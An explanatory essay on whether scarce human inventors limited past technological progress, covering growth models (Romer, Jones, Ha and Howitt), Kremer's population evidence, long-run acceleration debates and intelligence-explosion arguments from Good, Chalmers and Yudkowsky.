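# Was past technological progress limited by human intelligence, and what happens to growth if machines can invent?

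## What is the claim that human intelligence limited past progress?

The claim that human intelligence limited past progress means that new technology arrived slowly because only people could invent it, and too few people, or too few able people, were doing so. If so, machines that can invent would lift the limit, and technology and incomes could grow much faster than they ever have. Economists approach the claim through models of growth, philosophers approach it through an argument about machines that design better machines, and people who run AI companies use it as a forecast. In his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called intelligence and energy "the fundamental limiters on human progress" and expected both to become abundant in the 2030s. He treated intelligence as one of two limits, and added good governance as a condition.

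### The growth record

Economists usually measure progress by income per person, which is a country's output divided by its population. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones, 2021) puts American growth in income per person at around 2 per cent a year for the past 150 years. Dividing 70 by the yearly percentage gives the approximate doubling time (the "rule of 70"), so at 2 per cent, income doubles about every 35 years. Over 150 years, it multiplies nearly twentyfold.

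Growth was far slower in earlier millennia. The economist Robin Hanson has estimated that output in the farming era took about 900 years to double, which is growth of less than a tenth of one per cent a year. Most of that growth came from population increase, so income per person rose even more slowly.

The modern growth rate is surprising for its steadiness as well as its speed. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes a more recent essay by Jones on what Americans adopted after 1870: electric power, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, transistors and the internet. Many of these inventions also automated parts of research by improving instruments and equipment. Yet none seems to have changed the country's long-run growth rate. The blog post offers one possible reading, that it took all these inventions just to keep growth at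 2 per cent. A theory of what limited progress therefore has to explain both an enormous acceleration at some point in the last few centuries and the lack of another in the century and a half that followed.

Income can rise for reasons that have little to do with invention, such as a larger share of people working. Economists measure technology using total factor productivity (TFP), the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. In Jones's accounting for the United States since 1950, TFP accounts for 1.3 of the 2 percentage points of yearly growth, longer schooling for 0.5, and a rising share of people in work for 0.2. Because TFP is a remainder, it also includes things other than technology. Jones tentatively attributes 0.3 points of it to a better match of people and resources to jobs, based on evidence that includes declining discrimination against women and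 Black Americans, but says this number is very uncertain. That leaves roughly one point a year for new ideas.

Unlike most goods, an idea can be used by everyone at once. A million workers need a million computers, but they can all use the same spreadsheet program, which has to be written only once. Economists call goods of this kind nonrival. Jones explains that income per person therefore depends on the total stock of ideas, not on the number of ideas per head. Ideas also cross borders. Singapore's growth depends partly on inventions made elsewhere, and so does America's 2 per cent growth.

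### The argument in steps

The case for expecting a break with this record has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Past inventions came from human minds.
2. The supply of minds grew slowly, and their quality hardly changed.
3. Tools helped those minds but did not invent.
4. Machines that invent would be a form of capital, and people can multiply them as they multiply other capital.
5. So automating invention would end slow progress.

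Hardly anyone disputes premise 1. Jones thinks history clearly shows that ideas come from "the hard work and serendipity of people".

Premise 2 is mostly right, but each half needs a qualification. In Jones's calculation, the American labour force grows by 1 per cent a year, so it doubles in 70 years, and no government or firm can quickly produce a larger generation of adults. But the number of researchers grew faster than the number of workers, because a rising share of workers went into research. Quality also changed, if it includes training. Average schooling rose from about 4 years in 1900 to 13 by the end of the century, and the usual estimate is that each extra year raises a worker's output by 5 to 7 per cent.

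Jones argues that schooling can raise the quality of researchers only up to a limit. Once every researcher has had twenty years of education, researchers are better than untrained people by some fixed multiple. For quality to keep rising exponentially, a child whose parents had twice as much human capital (skill and knowledge) would have to learn twice as much in every hour of school. Jones finds essentially no evidence that this happens.

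Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, observed that agriculture, science and computers all brought large gains, but that humans could never use those gains to give themselves bigger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. A machine could, in principle, use its gains to make comparable improvements to itself.

Premise 3 is more open to dispute, since instruments and computers have long done parts of research, and how one describes those parts affects the forecast. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, model AI as the latest form of an automation process at least 200 years old, which runs from the spinning jenny through steam and electricity to computer chips. They point out that this approach lets them use historical experience to discipline the model. They treat the automation of idea-making as a separate case,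 which may have different results. Holding premise 3 in its strict form means giving up some of that historical guidance, because on the strict view no earlier machine did the relevant work.

Premise 4 depends on the difference between raising a scientist and buying equipment. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes how recent models treat this difference. If AI can do research as well as a person, the amount of AI research labour equals the computing power devoted to the work multiplied by how efficiently the AI uses it. Doubling either one doubles the workforce. Research also improves efficiency, so AI researchers can, in effect, increase their own numbers through their inventions, which human inventors never could.

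The conclusion still does not follow. Premises 1 to 4 establish that inventors were scarce and might soon be plentiful, but more inventors would speed up progress only if their scarcity was what limited it. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) considers it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence makes growth accelerate. But "weak links", essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output, would probably slow the acceleration.

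### Three meanings of "limited"

A good deal of confusion comes from the word "limited", which can carry at least three meanings here.

- **Source:** minds were the only place new ideas came from.
- **Number:** more minds would have produced faster progress.
- **Quality:** smarter minds would have produced faster progress.

People often argue for the claim about source, which is easy to defend, and then draw conclusions that need one of the other two claims. An example from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, shows why those conclusions don't follow from the first claim alone. Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) quotes him saying that an air force needs both planes and pilots, and that hiring more pilots does little good once the planes run out. Amodei wants people to think about intelligence the same way, and to look for whatever becomes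 scarce when intelligence no longer is.

An input limits output to the degree that more of the input raises the output. Economists measure this with an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a one per cent change in another. If Amodei's air force has 100 planes and 80 pilots, and each plane needs one pilot, then increasing the number of pilots by ten per cent, from 80 to 88, puts ten per cent more planes in the air, so the elasticity is 1. If it has 120 pilots, ten per cent more puts no extra planes in the air, so the elasticity is 0. Pilots no longer limit the number of planes in the air, although every plane still needs one.

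Most real inputs fall somewhere in between. Jones uses an elasticity of one third for the long-run effect of the number of researchers on income per person, and allows that other values are possible. At one third, doubling the number of researchers eventually raises income per person by about 26 per cent, and doubling income takes eight times as many researchers. Even this elasticity is compatible with the argument, because the number of machines might grow far more than human populations ever have. A thousandfold increase in research effort would raise income per person tenfold at the same elasticity.

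The elasticity may not stay the same as the number of minds grows. The air force with 80 pilots has an elasticity of 1, but doubling its pilots to 160 puts only 25 per cent more planes in the air, because it runs out of planes before all the new pilots can fly. Similarly, even if history shows that somewhat more minds brought somewhat more progress, we can't infer from that how much progress a billion machine minds would bring.

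The claim about quality is harder to test against history than the claim about number. Population size has varied a great deal between times and places, but nobody has observed a society whose ablest members were far beyond the human range. The closest evidence available is about talent that went unused. Jones asks how many gifted researchers the world missed because China and India were poor and because barriers kept women out of invention. Finding them would make the average researcher more able, but only within the existing human range.

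### What "unquestionably" assumes

The best-known form of the argument is about the quality of intelligence. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is itself an intellectual activity, he reasoned, this machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and that the first such machine would be "the last invention that man need ever ...".

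Good's "unquestionably" rests on two assumptions. As Ord notes, the reasoning assumes that the design step can repeat, with the first machine making a second, the second making a third, and so on, each better at design than its maker. It also assumes that the gains do not shrink along the way. *The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010), which sets out Good's reasoning as formal premises, calls this second assumption the "proportionality thesis", which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

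If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the one before, the forty-ninth is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. In Chalmers's example of failure, a 10 per cent gain leads to a 5 per cent gain, then 2.5 per cent, and so on, and intelligence never rises more than about 21 per cent above where it began. Both series begin with the same 10 per cent gain, so an observer who saw one machine design a slightly better one could not tell which series was under way.

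Chalmers considers other ways the thesis could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Chalmers thinks diminishing returns are perhaps the most serious obstacle but still finds the thesis fairly plausible, partly because small differences among people seem to produce large differences in what they design. His example is that Turing's abilities led to the computer, while an average person's led to nothing important. This is weak support because it rests on one famous case and concerns differences within the human range, but the argument needs a ratio that holds well beyond it.

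Yudkowsky treats the matter as an open quantitative question and illustrates it with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction grows by itself only if each neutron leads, on average, to more than one new neutron. In the Chicago experiment the average was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because a small fraction of the neutrons arrived late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a feedback loop depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much each round adds. Yudkowsky expects the equivalent number for machine intelligence to be well above one. The philosopher David Thorstad disagrees, arguing in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the growth assumptions behind such predictions lack adequate support.

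Even a real explosion in Good's sense would be an explosion in the ability to design intelligent machines, which most people care about only for its possible effects in other fields, such as medicine or energy. Chalmers treats those effects as a separate condition, because other abilities will rise with machine design only to the extent that they correlate with it. How well they correlate has to be established for each ability. Chalmers thinks scientific ability is more likely than happiness to correlate with machine design.

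## How do growth models tie invention to the number of researchers?

Good's argument depends on whether each round of improvement makes the next one easier or harder. Economists who study growth disagree about this too. In their models, the answer depends largely on the size of one exponent, which determines whether a fixed number of inventors can keep progress going.

### Solow and Romer

The growth model that the economist Robert Solow published in 1956 contains no inventors. Firms make output from labour, capital and technology. Each extra machine per worker adds less output than the one before, so investment alone can't keep income growing. Lasting growth comes from technology, which in this model improves at a steady rate that nobody in the economy influences.

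A country that starts to invest more will therefore grow faster for a while and end up richer, but its growth rate then returns to where it was. Economists call this a level effect, and they call a permanent change in the growth rate a growth effect. Jones (1995), in *Time Series Tests of Endogenous Growth Models*, found such level effects in rich countries after 1950. Investing one more percentage point of output raised income per person by about 1 per cent, and nearly all of the rise came within six years.

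Paul Romer's model of 1990, for which he received a Nobel Prize in 2018, brought the inventors in. Its central equation, in simplified form, is

dA/dt = δ L A

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant for how productive they are. Dividing both sides by A gives a growth rate of δL. Suppose 100,000 researchers produce growth of 2 per cent a year. The same 100,000 will go on producing 2 per cent a year for ever, and 200,000 would produce 4 per cent.

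This result depends on the A on the right-hand side. When technology is twice as advanced, the same number of researchers add twice as much to it each year, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. This holds if, for example, every invention improves a product by the same percentage, however good the product already is.

*Product Variety* (Aghion and Howitt, 2008) distinguishes two branches of the theory. In Romer's branch, innovation creates new varieties of product. In the "Schumpeterian" branch, which Aghion and Howitt began in 1992, innovation creates better products that make the old ones obsolete. The early models in both branches make growth proportional to research, so a subsidy that moves workers into research permanently raises the growth rate.

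### Jones's objection

Models in which growth is proportional to the number of researchers predict that growth should have risen sharply in the twentieth century, but it did not. Jones pointed out that the number of American scientists and engineers in research and development (R&D) rose from under 200,000 in 1950 to almost a million by the late 1980s. Japan's rose from about 120,000 in 1965 to over 400,000 in 1987. Over these periods, total factor productivity (TFP) growth had no clear trend in the United States or Germany, and it fell in France and Japan.

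Growth in American income per person was just as steady over a longer span. Jones imagined an economist in 1929 who draws a trend line through the previous fifty years and extends it to 1987. The forecast is only about 5 per cent too high.

Average growth rates are hard to measure precisely because growth varies from year to year. Jones's 95 per cent confidence interval for the change in average growth between 1880–1929 and 1950–1987 runs from a fall of 1.69 percentage points to a rise of 1.88. Even the top of that range is well below the rise predicted by the early models, in which a fivefold increase in researchers should have taken growth from 2 per cent a year to 10.

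Jones also considered whether a single country is the wrong unit, since ideas cross borders. Combining the four countries doesn't help, because the number of researchers rose steeply in each.

### The idea production function

Jones's remedy, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (1995), was to keep Romer's researchers but let ideas become harder to find. With an allowance for duplicated work, the equation becomes the idea production function:

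dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

The left-hand side is the flow of new technology in a period. On the right, δ is again a constant for the general productivity of research, and L is research effort.

The duplication parameter λ determines how much adding researchers increases the flow of new ideas at a given moment. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the flow if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41 per cent if λ is 0.5, perhaps because rival laboratories are trying to develop the same drug.

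The last term, A^(1−β), represents the effect of past discoveries on new ones. Earlier knowledge can help researchers, as calculus helped physicists, but the easiest discoveries may already have been made. The difficulty parameter β measures the net effect. At β = 0, the exponent on A is 1, as in Romer's model, and a given number of researchers raises A by the same percentage each year. At β = 1, they add the same absolute amount each year, which is a shrinking percentage as A grows. Above 1, the absolute amount shrinks too.

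Jones's 2021 paper gives a value of roughly 3 for the whole American economy if λ is 1. The calculations below use 3.1. At that value, each time technology doubles, a given number of researchers produces less than a quarter as much new technology per year as before. Research effort has to rise 8.6-fold with each doubling to keep technology growing at the same percentage rate.

The long-run growth rate can be derived in three steps. Here g is the growth rate of technology and n is the growth rate of research effort.

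1. Divide the equation by A, which gives g = δ L^λ A^(−β).
2. Find how fast g itself is changing. L grows at rate n and has the exponent λ, so it pushes g up at the rate λn. A grows at rate g and has the exponent −β, so it pulls g down at the rate βg. The percentage change in g is therefore λn − βg.
3. Set this to zero. Growth is steady when g = λn/β.

Growth moves towards λn/β. If it is above that rate, ideas get harder to find faster than research effort expands, so growth falls, and if it is below, the opposite happens and growth rises.

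With λ = 1, β = 3.1 and research effort growing by 4 per cent a year, technology grows by 4/3.1, or about 1.3 per cent a year. It doubles every 54 years, while research effort rises 8.6-fold, just enough to offset the extra difficulty.

Economists call these models semi-endogenous. Growth comes from research inside the model, but its long-run rate depends on how fast research effort grows. As long as the researchers are people, that depends on population growth, because the share of workers in research can rise for decades but can't pass 100 per cent.

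The long-run growth rate, λn/β, does not depend on δ or the size of L, so a one-off increase in the number of researchers raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. If the economy in the example suddenly doubled its researchers and then let their number grow at 4 per cent as before, technology would grow at 2.6 per cent at first. Half of the increase in the growth rate would disappear within ten years, and technology would end up about 25 per cent above its old path. Recent models in this tradition give the same result. In *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), changes that raise the intensity or efficiency of research affect the level of technology, sometimes through a long transition, but not the long-run growth rate.

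Such transitions can last longer than a human lifetime. Jones calculated how long an economy growing at 2 per cent would take to get halfway back to a long-run rate of 1 per cent. It takes 14 years if β is 3, and 203 years if β is 0.2, his figure for computer chips.

Slow transitions help explain how American growth stayed steady while depending on a temporary rise in the share of workers doing research. According to Jones (2002), the share of American workers who were R&D scientists and engineers roughly tripled between 1950 and 1993, to more than 0.75 per cent. In the 2021 paper, he attributes about 0.7 of the one percentage point of yearly growth from ideas to the rising share of people in research, and 0.3 to a growing labour force. The split is uncertain, because he assumed the elasticity of one third and calculated the growth of the research share from it. But if it is roughly right,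 most of the growth from new ideas since 1950 came from a shift into research that has to end at some point.

### When research effort stops growing

Suppose that in the worked example the number of researchers stops growing but does not fall. Everyone in research keeps working, and technology keeps improving. With n at zero, though, nothing offsets the rising difficulty, and the growth rate begins to decline. If it starts at g₀, then after t years it is

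g = g₀ / (1 + βg₀t)

The growth rate halves after 1/(βg₀) years. In the example, βg₀ is 0.04, so the first halving takes 25 years, the second 50 and the third 100.

| Years since effort stopped growing | Growth of technology (% a year) | Technology (start = 1) | Technology if effort had kept growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.29 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 25 | 0.65 | 1.25 | 1.4 |
| 75 | 0.32 | 1.56 | 2.6 |
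| 175 | 0.16 | 1.96 | 9.6 |

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) solves the same equation over time and shows that A^β rises in proportion to cumulative research effort, after allowing for duplication. When effort has been growing at 4 per cent a year, all past research equals 25 years of work at the current rate. If effort then stays at that rate, the total doubles in another 25 years. With λ/β at 1/3.1, doubling cumulative effort produces 1/3.1 of a doubling in technology, which is a rise of 25 per cent. That rise therefore takes 25 years, and the next 25 per cent takes 50 because the total has to double again.

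New Things Under the Sun's *What if we could automate invention?* describes a version of this model without equations. Civilisation climbs a staircase on which each step takes twice as many inventor-years as the last. If the number of inventors doubles every century, people climb one step a century, but if the number stops growing, each step takes twice as long as the one before.

The fading depends on β being above zero. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that, with a constant amount of research labour, growth fades if the exponent on A is below 1, stays constant if it is exactly 1, and accelerates if it is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues consider the exponent well below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. But these cases apply when technology doesn't produce the research inputs itself, which has been true of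 human researchers so far. Machine researchers would give A a second way to contribute to new technology.

### One brilliant researcher or many weak ones

The previous section separated the claim that more minds would have sped up progress from the claim that smarter minds would have. The idea production function doesn't make this distinction, because it represents all researchers by a single number, L. L can be a head count or a count that gives abler people more weight, but any mix of researchers with the same L produces the same flow of ideas.

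Tadepalli objects that in the standard model, enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. His example is Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In the model, some number of first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford. A λ below 1 makes that number larger, but it is still finite. Tadepalli calls this implausible for AI research, and he instead divides research into tasks, some of which a weak AI system can't do no matter how many copies of it are running.

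The assumption causes less error when economists apply the equation to a whole country over decades, because the mix of abilities changes slowly, but it still matters. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) cites work by Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that the average ability of researchers fell as a larger share of the population entered research. If so, a head count overstates the growth in effective effort, and part of what looks like increasing difficulty is a decline in average ability. Correcting for this raises the estimated returns to research, λ/β, from about 1/3 to about 3/5. If research effort grew by 4 per cent a year in these corrected units, long-run growth would be 2.4 per cent with the higher estimate and 1.3 per cent with the lower one.

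The model also treats δ as constant. Trammell, in *Second-wave endogenous growth models and automation*, mentions two reasons it might not be. Dinopoulos and Syropoulos consider whether rent-seeking has absorbed the extra research capacity, and the entrepreneur Patrick Collison has suggested that red tape and cultural change made researchers less productive. A steadily falling δ would produce much the same record as a positive β, with many more researchers and no faster growth. Jones thought it ad hoc to save the early models by assuming that productivity continually declines for reasons outside the model. The difference still matters for policy, because a government could in principle remove red tape but couldn't replenish the supply of easy discoveries.

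### Can constant effort sustain growth?

Many economists reject the conclusion that growth must fade when research effort stops growing. Alwyn Young, Pietro Peretto, Peter Howitt and others responded to Jones with a second generation of "fully endogenous" models, in which larger populations develop more products. If 1,000 researchers are spread evenly over 100 products, ten work on improving each one. If the population doubles, there are 2,000 researchers and 200 products, so each product still has ten researchers and improves at the same rate as before. The number of products grows because each entrepreneur needs a monopoly on something new to recover the cost of inventing it.

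In these models, long-run growth depends on the share of resources a society puts into research. An economy with a constant population and a constant research share can grow forever, and a higher share makes growth permanently faster.

Ha and Howitt (2006), in *Accounting for Trends in Productivity and R&D*, applied Jones's method to his own model and found evidence against it. In the semi-endogenous model, technology can keep growing steadily only if research effort does too. But the growth rate of R&D labour in the leading economies fell by more than two-thirds after 1953, and American TFP growth showed no matching decline up to 2000. American R&D spending stayed between 2.1 and 2.9 per cent of GDP every year from 1957 to 2000, as the fully endogenous models require. Ha and Howitt also used both theories to forecast productivity, and the semi-endogenous forecasts repeatedly showed a slowdown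 that had not occurred.

This evidence is good but has weaknesses. Ha and Howitt accept that the whole half-century might have been a transition, though they add that such long lags would make the theory's long-run predictions untestable and of little use for policy. Their case is stronger for spending than for people, because the share of workers in research did rise, as Jones had found. Their data also end in 2000. Jones notes that American growth has been slower since about 2003, which fits the slowdown his model predicted, although it could have other causes.

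Later tests have produced conflicting results. *Semi-Endogenous Versus Schumpeterian Growth Models*, which uses a century of data from OECD countries, supports fully endogenous theory. Barcenilla-Visús, López-Pueyo and Sanaú-Villarroya (2014), in *Semi-endogenous versus fully endogenous growth theory*, studied ten manufacturing sectors in six countries and found strong support for semi-endogenous theory. Herzer (2020), in *Semi-endogenous versus Schumpeterian growth models*, reviewed the literature and found much support for Schumpeterian theory, but also found limitations in every study, such as the use of patent counts to measure new knowledge.

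A more direct test is to look at single products. If ten researchers per product are enough to sustain growth, the effort needed to keep improving a product shouldn't rise. Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb found in 2020 that it does rise for products from computer chips to soybeans.

Aghion, Bergeaud and colleagues (2026), in *Resetting the Innovation Clock*, accept this finding and build a fully endogenous model around it. In their model, each product gets harder to improve until its maker runs out of ideas, and then a new kind of product with more room for improvement replaces it. For example, when engineers could do little more to improve film cameras, digital cameras gave them sensors and image processing to work on. After fitting the model to American data, they find that ending population growth lowers long-run growth in income per person only from 2 per cent to 1.78 per cent. In Jones's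 model, income growth would eventually fall to zero.

Their result requires each new product to start at a quality proportional to the current average, so that new products build on progress across the whole economy. If they started at a fixed quality instead, the model would become semi-endogenous again. Both sides now accept that ideas get harder to find within a field, but they disagree about whether new fields keep arriving with as much room for improvement as the old ones had.

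Trammell raises a different problem for models in which growing variety holds back growth. If growth depends on the number of researchers per product, a society could grow much faster by putting all its researchers to work on fewer products. In the example above, assigning all 2,000 researchers to the original 100 products would put twenty on each. *The Extreme Inefficiency of the Schumpeterian Solution to Scale Effects* (2026) calculates that, under standard assumptions, permanently shrinking the range of goods to early modern levels would be worth about as much as a hundredfold rise in the level of output. It is hard to believe that every country has overlooked a gain of that size. Trammell thinks increasing difficulty explains most of the fall in progress per unit of research effort. He does not think it explains all of the fall, partly because so many growth theorists believe growing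 variety is responsible.

Young's original model avoids the problem by assuming that extra researchers on the same product add very little, however many there are. This corresponds to a λ close to zero in the idea production function. The historical data don't rule this out because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, estimates from such data give the ratio λ/β but not whether both numbers are high or both are low.

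While research effort grows at a steady few per cent a year, economies with the same ratio of λ to β grow at the same rate. For example, an economy with λ = 1 and β = 3.1 and one with λ = 0.1 and β = 0.31 both grow at 1.3 per cent a year when effort grows at 4 per cent. Machines might one day multiply research effort by a thousand. Both economies would then eventually reach a level of technology about nine times higher than they otherwise would have. Technology would more than triple within a year in the first economy, but in the second, growth would rise only to 2.6 per cent a year and the transition would take centuries.

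## Did larger populations invent faster over the long run of history?

Research effort has grown too steadily in modern times to show the effect of a very large change in the number of inventors, but population has varied far more over the whole of history. Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, used estimates of about 4 million people in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1, 720 million in 1750 and 5.3 billion in 1990. He concluded that technology advanced faster when more people were alive to invent it.

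### From people to ideas to food

Kremer's model is a loop with three links:

1. More people produce more ideas. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, and everyone can use the result, so twice as many people make technology grow twice as fast.
2. Ideas raise the food supply. A plough or a better crop gets more food from the same land.
3. Food raises the population. When people have more than a bare living, more of their children survive. Numbers grow until there is so little land per person that income falls back to where it was.

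The third link, from the economist Thomas Malthus, fits most of recorded history. *WEEK 2* (DeLong, 2026), part of a graduate course in economic history, describes the years from 5000 BC to 1500 as a time when better technology increased the population without improving people's lives. Those who gave up hunting and gathering to farm wheat, rice and maize even became shorter and sicker.

If income per person always returns to the same level, population can serve as a measure of technology. Suppose 1 per cent more land would raise output by a third of 1 per cent. Income per person is then proportional to A/L^(1/3), where A is technology and L is population. Income stays the same only if population grows in proportion to the cube of technology, so a 1 per cent improvement in technology supports about 3 per cent more people.

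The population growth rate is therefore proportional to the growth rate of technology, which is proportional to population. A population twice as large doubles in half the time. If the first doubling takes 1,000 years, the second takes 500 and the third 250. The doubling times add up to a limit of 2,000 years, when the model reaches a singularity and population becomes infinite. Under ordinary exponential growth, every doubling would take 1,000 years.

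In 1960 the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to two thousand years of population estimates. They announced, apparently as a joke, that the population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026.

### Kremer's two tests

Nobody can measure the technology of 5000 BC directly, but if the loop between population and technology holds, population's growth rate should be proportional to its size. If technology had improved at a pace unrelated to population, large populations would have grown no faster than small ones.

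Kremer divided the last million years into 37 periods and compared the population growth rate in each with the population at its start. Each additional billion people was associated with an increase of 0.52 percentage points in the annual growth rate, with a standard error of 0.03. Population size accounted for 92 per cent of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of historical estimates gave increases of between 0.50 and 0.82 points per billion people.

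The 92 per cent depends heavily on recent periods, when population and its growth rate were highest. When Kremer gave more weight to long periods, the effect of an extra billion people hardly changed, but the share of variation explained fell to 62 per cent. A correlation between two rising quantities is also weak evidence of causation. Kremer replied that few other variables rise in a pattern that matches population growth. The calendar year, for instance, explains almost none of the variation, because population growth did not increase steadily with time.

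His other test compares places at a single date. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world. People in the Old World (Asia, Europe and Africa), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island then had almost no contact with one another for thousands of years. If the regions started with similar technology and similar population densities, the larger ones had more inventors and should have developed more advanced technology.

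| Region | Land (million km²) | People around 1500 | People per km² | Technology around 1500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 | The most advanced, including ships that crossed oceans |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 | Farming, cities and elaborate calendars |
| Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 | Hunting and gathering, with boomerangs and spear-throwers |
| Tasmania | 0.07 | 1,200–5,000 | 0.018–0.074 | Hunting and gathering, without either |
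| Flinders Island | 0.0007 | None | 0 | The inhabitants had died out about 4,000 years after the separation |

The regions rank in the same order by technology as by land area. If population had no effect, the four regions that still had inhabitants would have a 1 in 24 chance of falling into this order, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included. The Tasmanians even lost their ancestors' ability to make bone tools. Small groups may struggle to retain techniques as well as to invent them, a possibility that researchers have since studied in experiments with groups of different sizes.

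This comparison avoids the problem of two quantities that rise together over time, but it is a single ranking of five places that differed in more than size. A large landmass, for example, is likely to have more plants and animals worth domesticating, which would help its people regardless of their number.

The model also fits the ranking better than the numbers. When Kremer adjusted it to match the Old World's population density, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, less than a sixth of the estimate in the table. The adjustment required population to have about six times as strong an effect on growth as in his other test. Kremer suggested several reasons, including differences in land quality and an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC.

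### One accelerating curve or a few eras

Kremer's work leaves open whether growth sped up all along or in a few jumps. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a more flexible model to the output of the whole world from 10,000 BC to 2019. Leaving aside depreciation and random shocks, its central equation is

growth rate of output = s × Y^B

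where Y is output and s is a constant. If B is 0, growth is constant, and if B is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's model. Any value above 0 produces explosive growth and eventually a singularity. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that the growth rate rises by about 46 per cent each time output doubles.

The random shocks in Roodman's model affect everything that comes after them, as a plague or an early invention of the wheel would. Most historical data fall close to the middle of the range the fitted model predicts. Its median date for infinite output is 2047. Roodman does not expect this, and treats an infinity as a sign that a model is missing something that matters at large scale. When he added natural resources that economic activity uses up, simulated output exploded and then collapsed.

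The model does worst on the last two centuries, missing both the Industrial Revolution, despite its built-in acceleration, and the steadier growth that followed. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), a less technical account, Roodman describes fitting the model only to data up to 1700 and then forecasting output in 1820. Actual output was higher than 95 per cent of the forecasts. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also near the top of the forecast range, while growth since 1990 has been slower than the model predicts.

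Separate eras of growth might explain the historical record better than a single accelerating curve. Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) described history as three periods of steady growth, with each new way of life growing unnoticed inside the old economy until it became the larger part. Output doubled about every 224,000 years among hunters, every 909 years among farmers, and every 6.3 years under industry. Hanson's model had an average error of 1.7 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for the best single accelerating curve, though it also had more adjustable parameters.

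World output has grown more slowly than Hanson's figure for industry implied. It was doubling about every 15 years when he wrote, and he attributed the difference to an unfinished transition that would pass its midpoint around 2020. In Roodman's data, output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019.

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) reviewed the population data and several archaeological datasets and found very little support for a long acceleration. He thinks a single transition in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution fits at least as well. He mainly objects to the data. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC all go back to one speculative paragraph in an older book. Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, who compiled most of the figures Kremer used, half-jokingly admitted that they sometimes "pulled numbers out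 of the sky."

Kremer argued that random errors would work against his result. If historians underestimate the population at one date, growth up to the next date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. Roodman shifted the oldest figures up or down by a factor of nearly three, with smaller shifts for later ones, and his median date moved only to 2043 or 2050. Kremer's argument deals well with random errors, and Roodman's test with a consistent bias, but neither helps if historians guessed when growth sped up.

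The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, accepted that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. An error of a factor of 1.5 in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to remove the apparent acceleration after it. But he argued that discarding the noisy figures leaves the question open and doesn't favour a single jump. He also noted that growth kept accelerating after 1500, when the records are better, and that a model with a few periods of constant growth fits those centuries badly.

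Growth certainly accelerated between 1500 and the middle of the twentieth century, but how much it accelerated before 1500 is largely unknown. That uncertainty weakens the case for extending the curve into the future, though growth might still accelerate again, as it has before. Hanson calculated that if growth sped up by as much in the next era as it did in previous ones, output would double about every two weeks. He extrapolated this from two or three transitions and offered it as speculation.

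### How hard ideas can be before the loop stops accelerating

Kremer's simplest model assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. Garfinkel found that the model may no longer predict acceleration if recent data are used to estimate one of its key parameters. The idea production function shows how this could happen. Combined with the Malthusian link, it gives

growth rate of population ∝ L^(λ − βs)

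where s is now land's share of output. Growth accelerates only if the exponent is above zero, which requires the returns to research, λ/β, to be greater than s.

With λ = 1 and β = 3.1, the returns to research are 0.32. If land's share is a third, which Kremer called a generous estimate, the exponent is almost zero and population grows at a steady rate. If the share is 0.1, the exponent is 0.69 and growth accelerates strongly. So the loop could have driven the acceleration even if ideas were as hard to find then as they are now, but only if land's share was well below a third.

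Modern data don't settle whether λ and β are both high or both low, but the same formula can help. By Kremer's figures, population rose 180-fold between 10,000 BC and 1750, and its growth rate rose about 100-fold. With land's share at 0.1, the loop would have raised the growth rate 36-fold if λ is 1 and β is 3.1, but only 1.4-fold if λ is 0.1 and β is 0.31. The early figures are rough, but 1.4-fold is so far below 100-fold that either λ is not close to zero or something other than population caused nearly all of the acceleration.

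### Why the largest population did not industrialise first

China had about 330 million people in 1800 and all of Europe had 180 million, yet the Industrial Revolution began in Britain. This seems to contradict the idea that larger populations invent faster.

Kremer replied that a country's own population is the wrong measure because ideas cross borders. He therefore tested regions that had no contact with one another.

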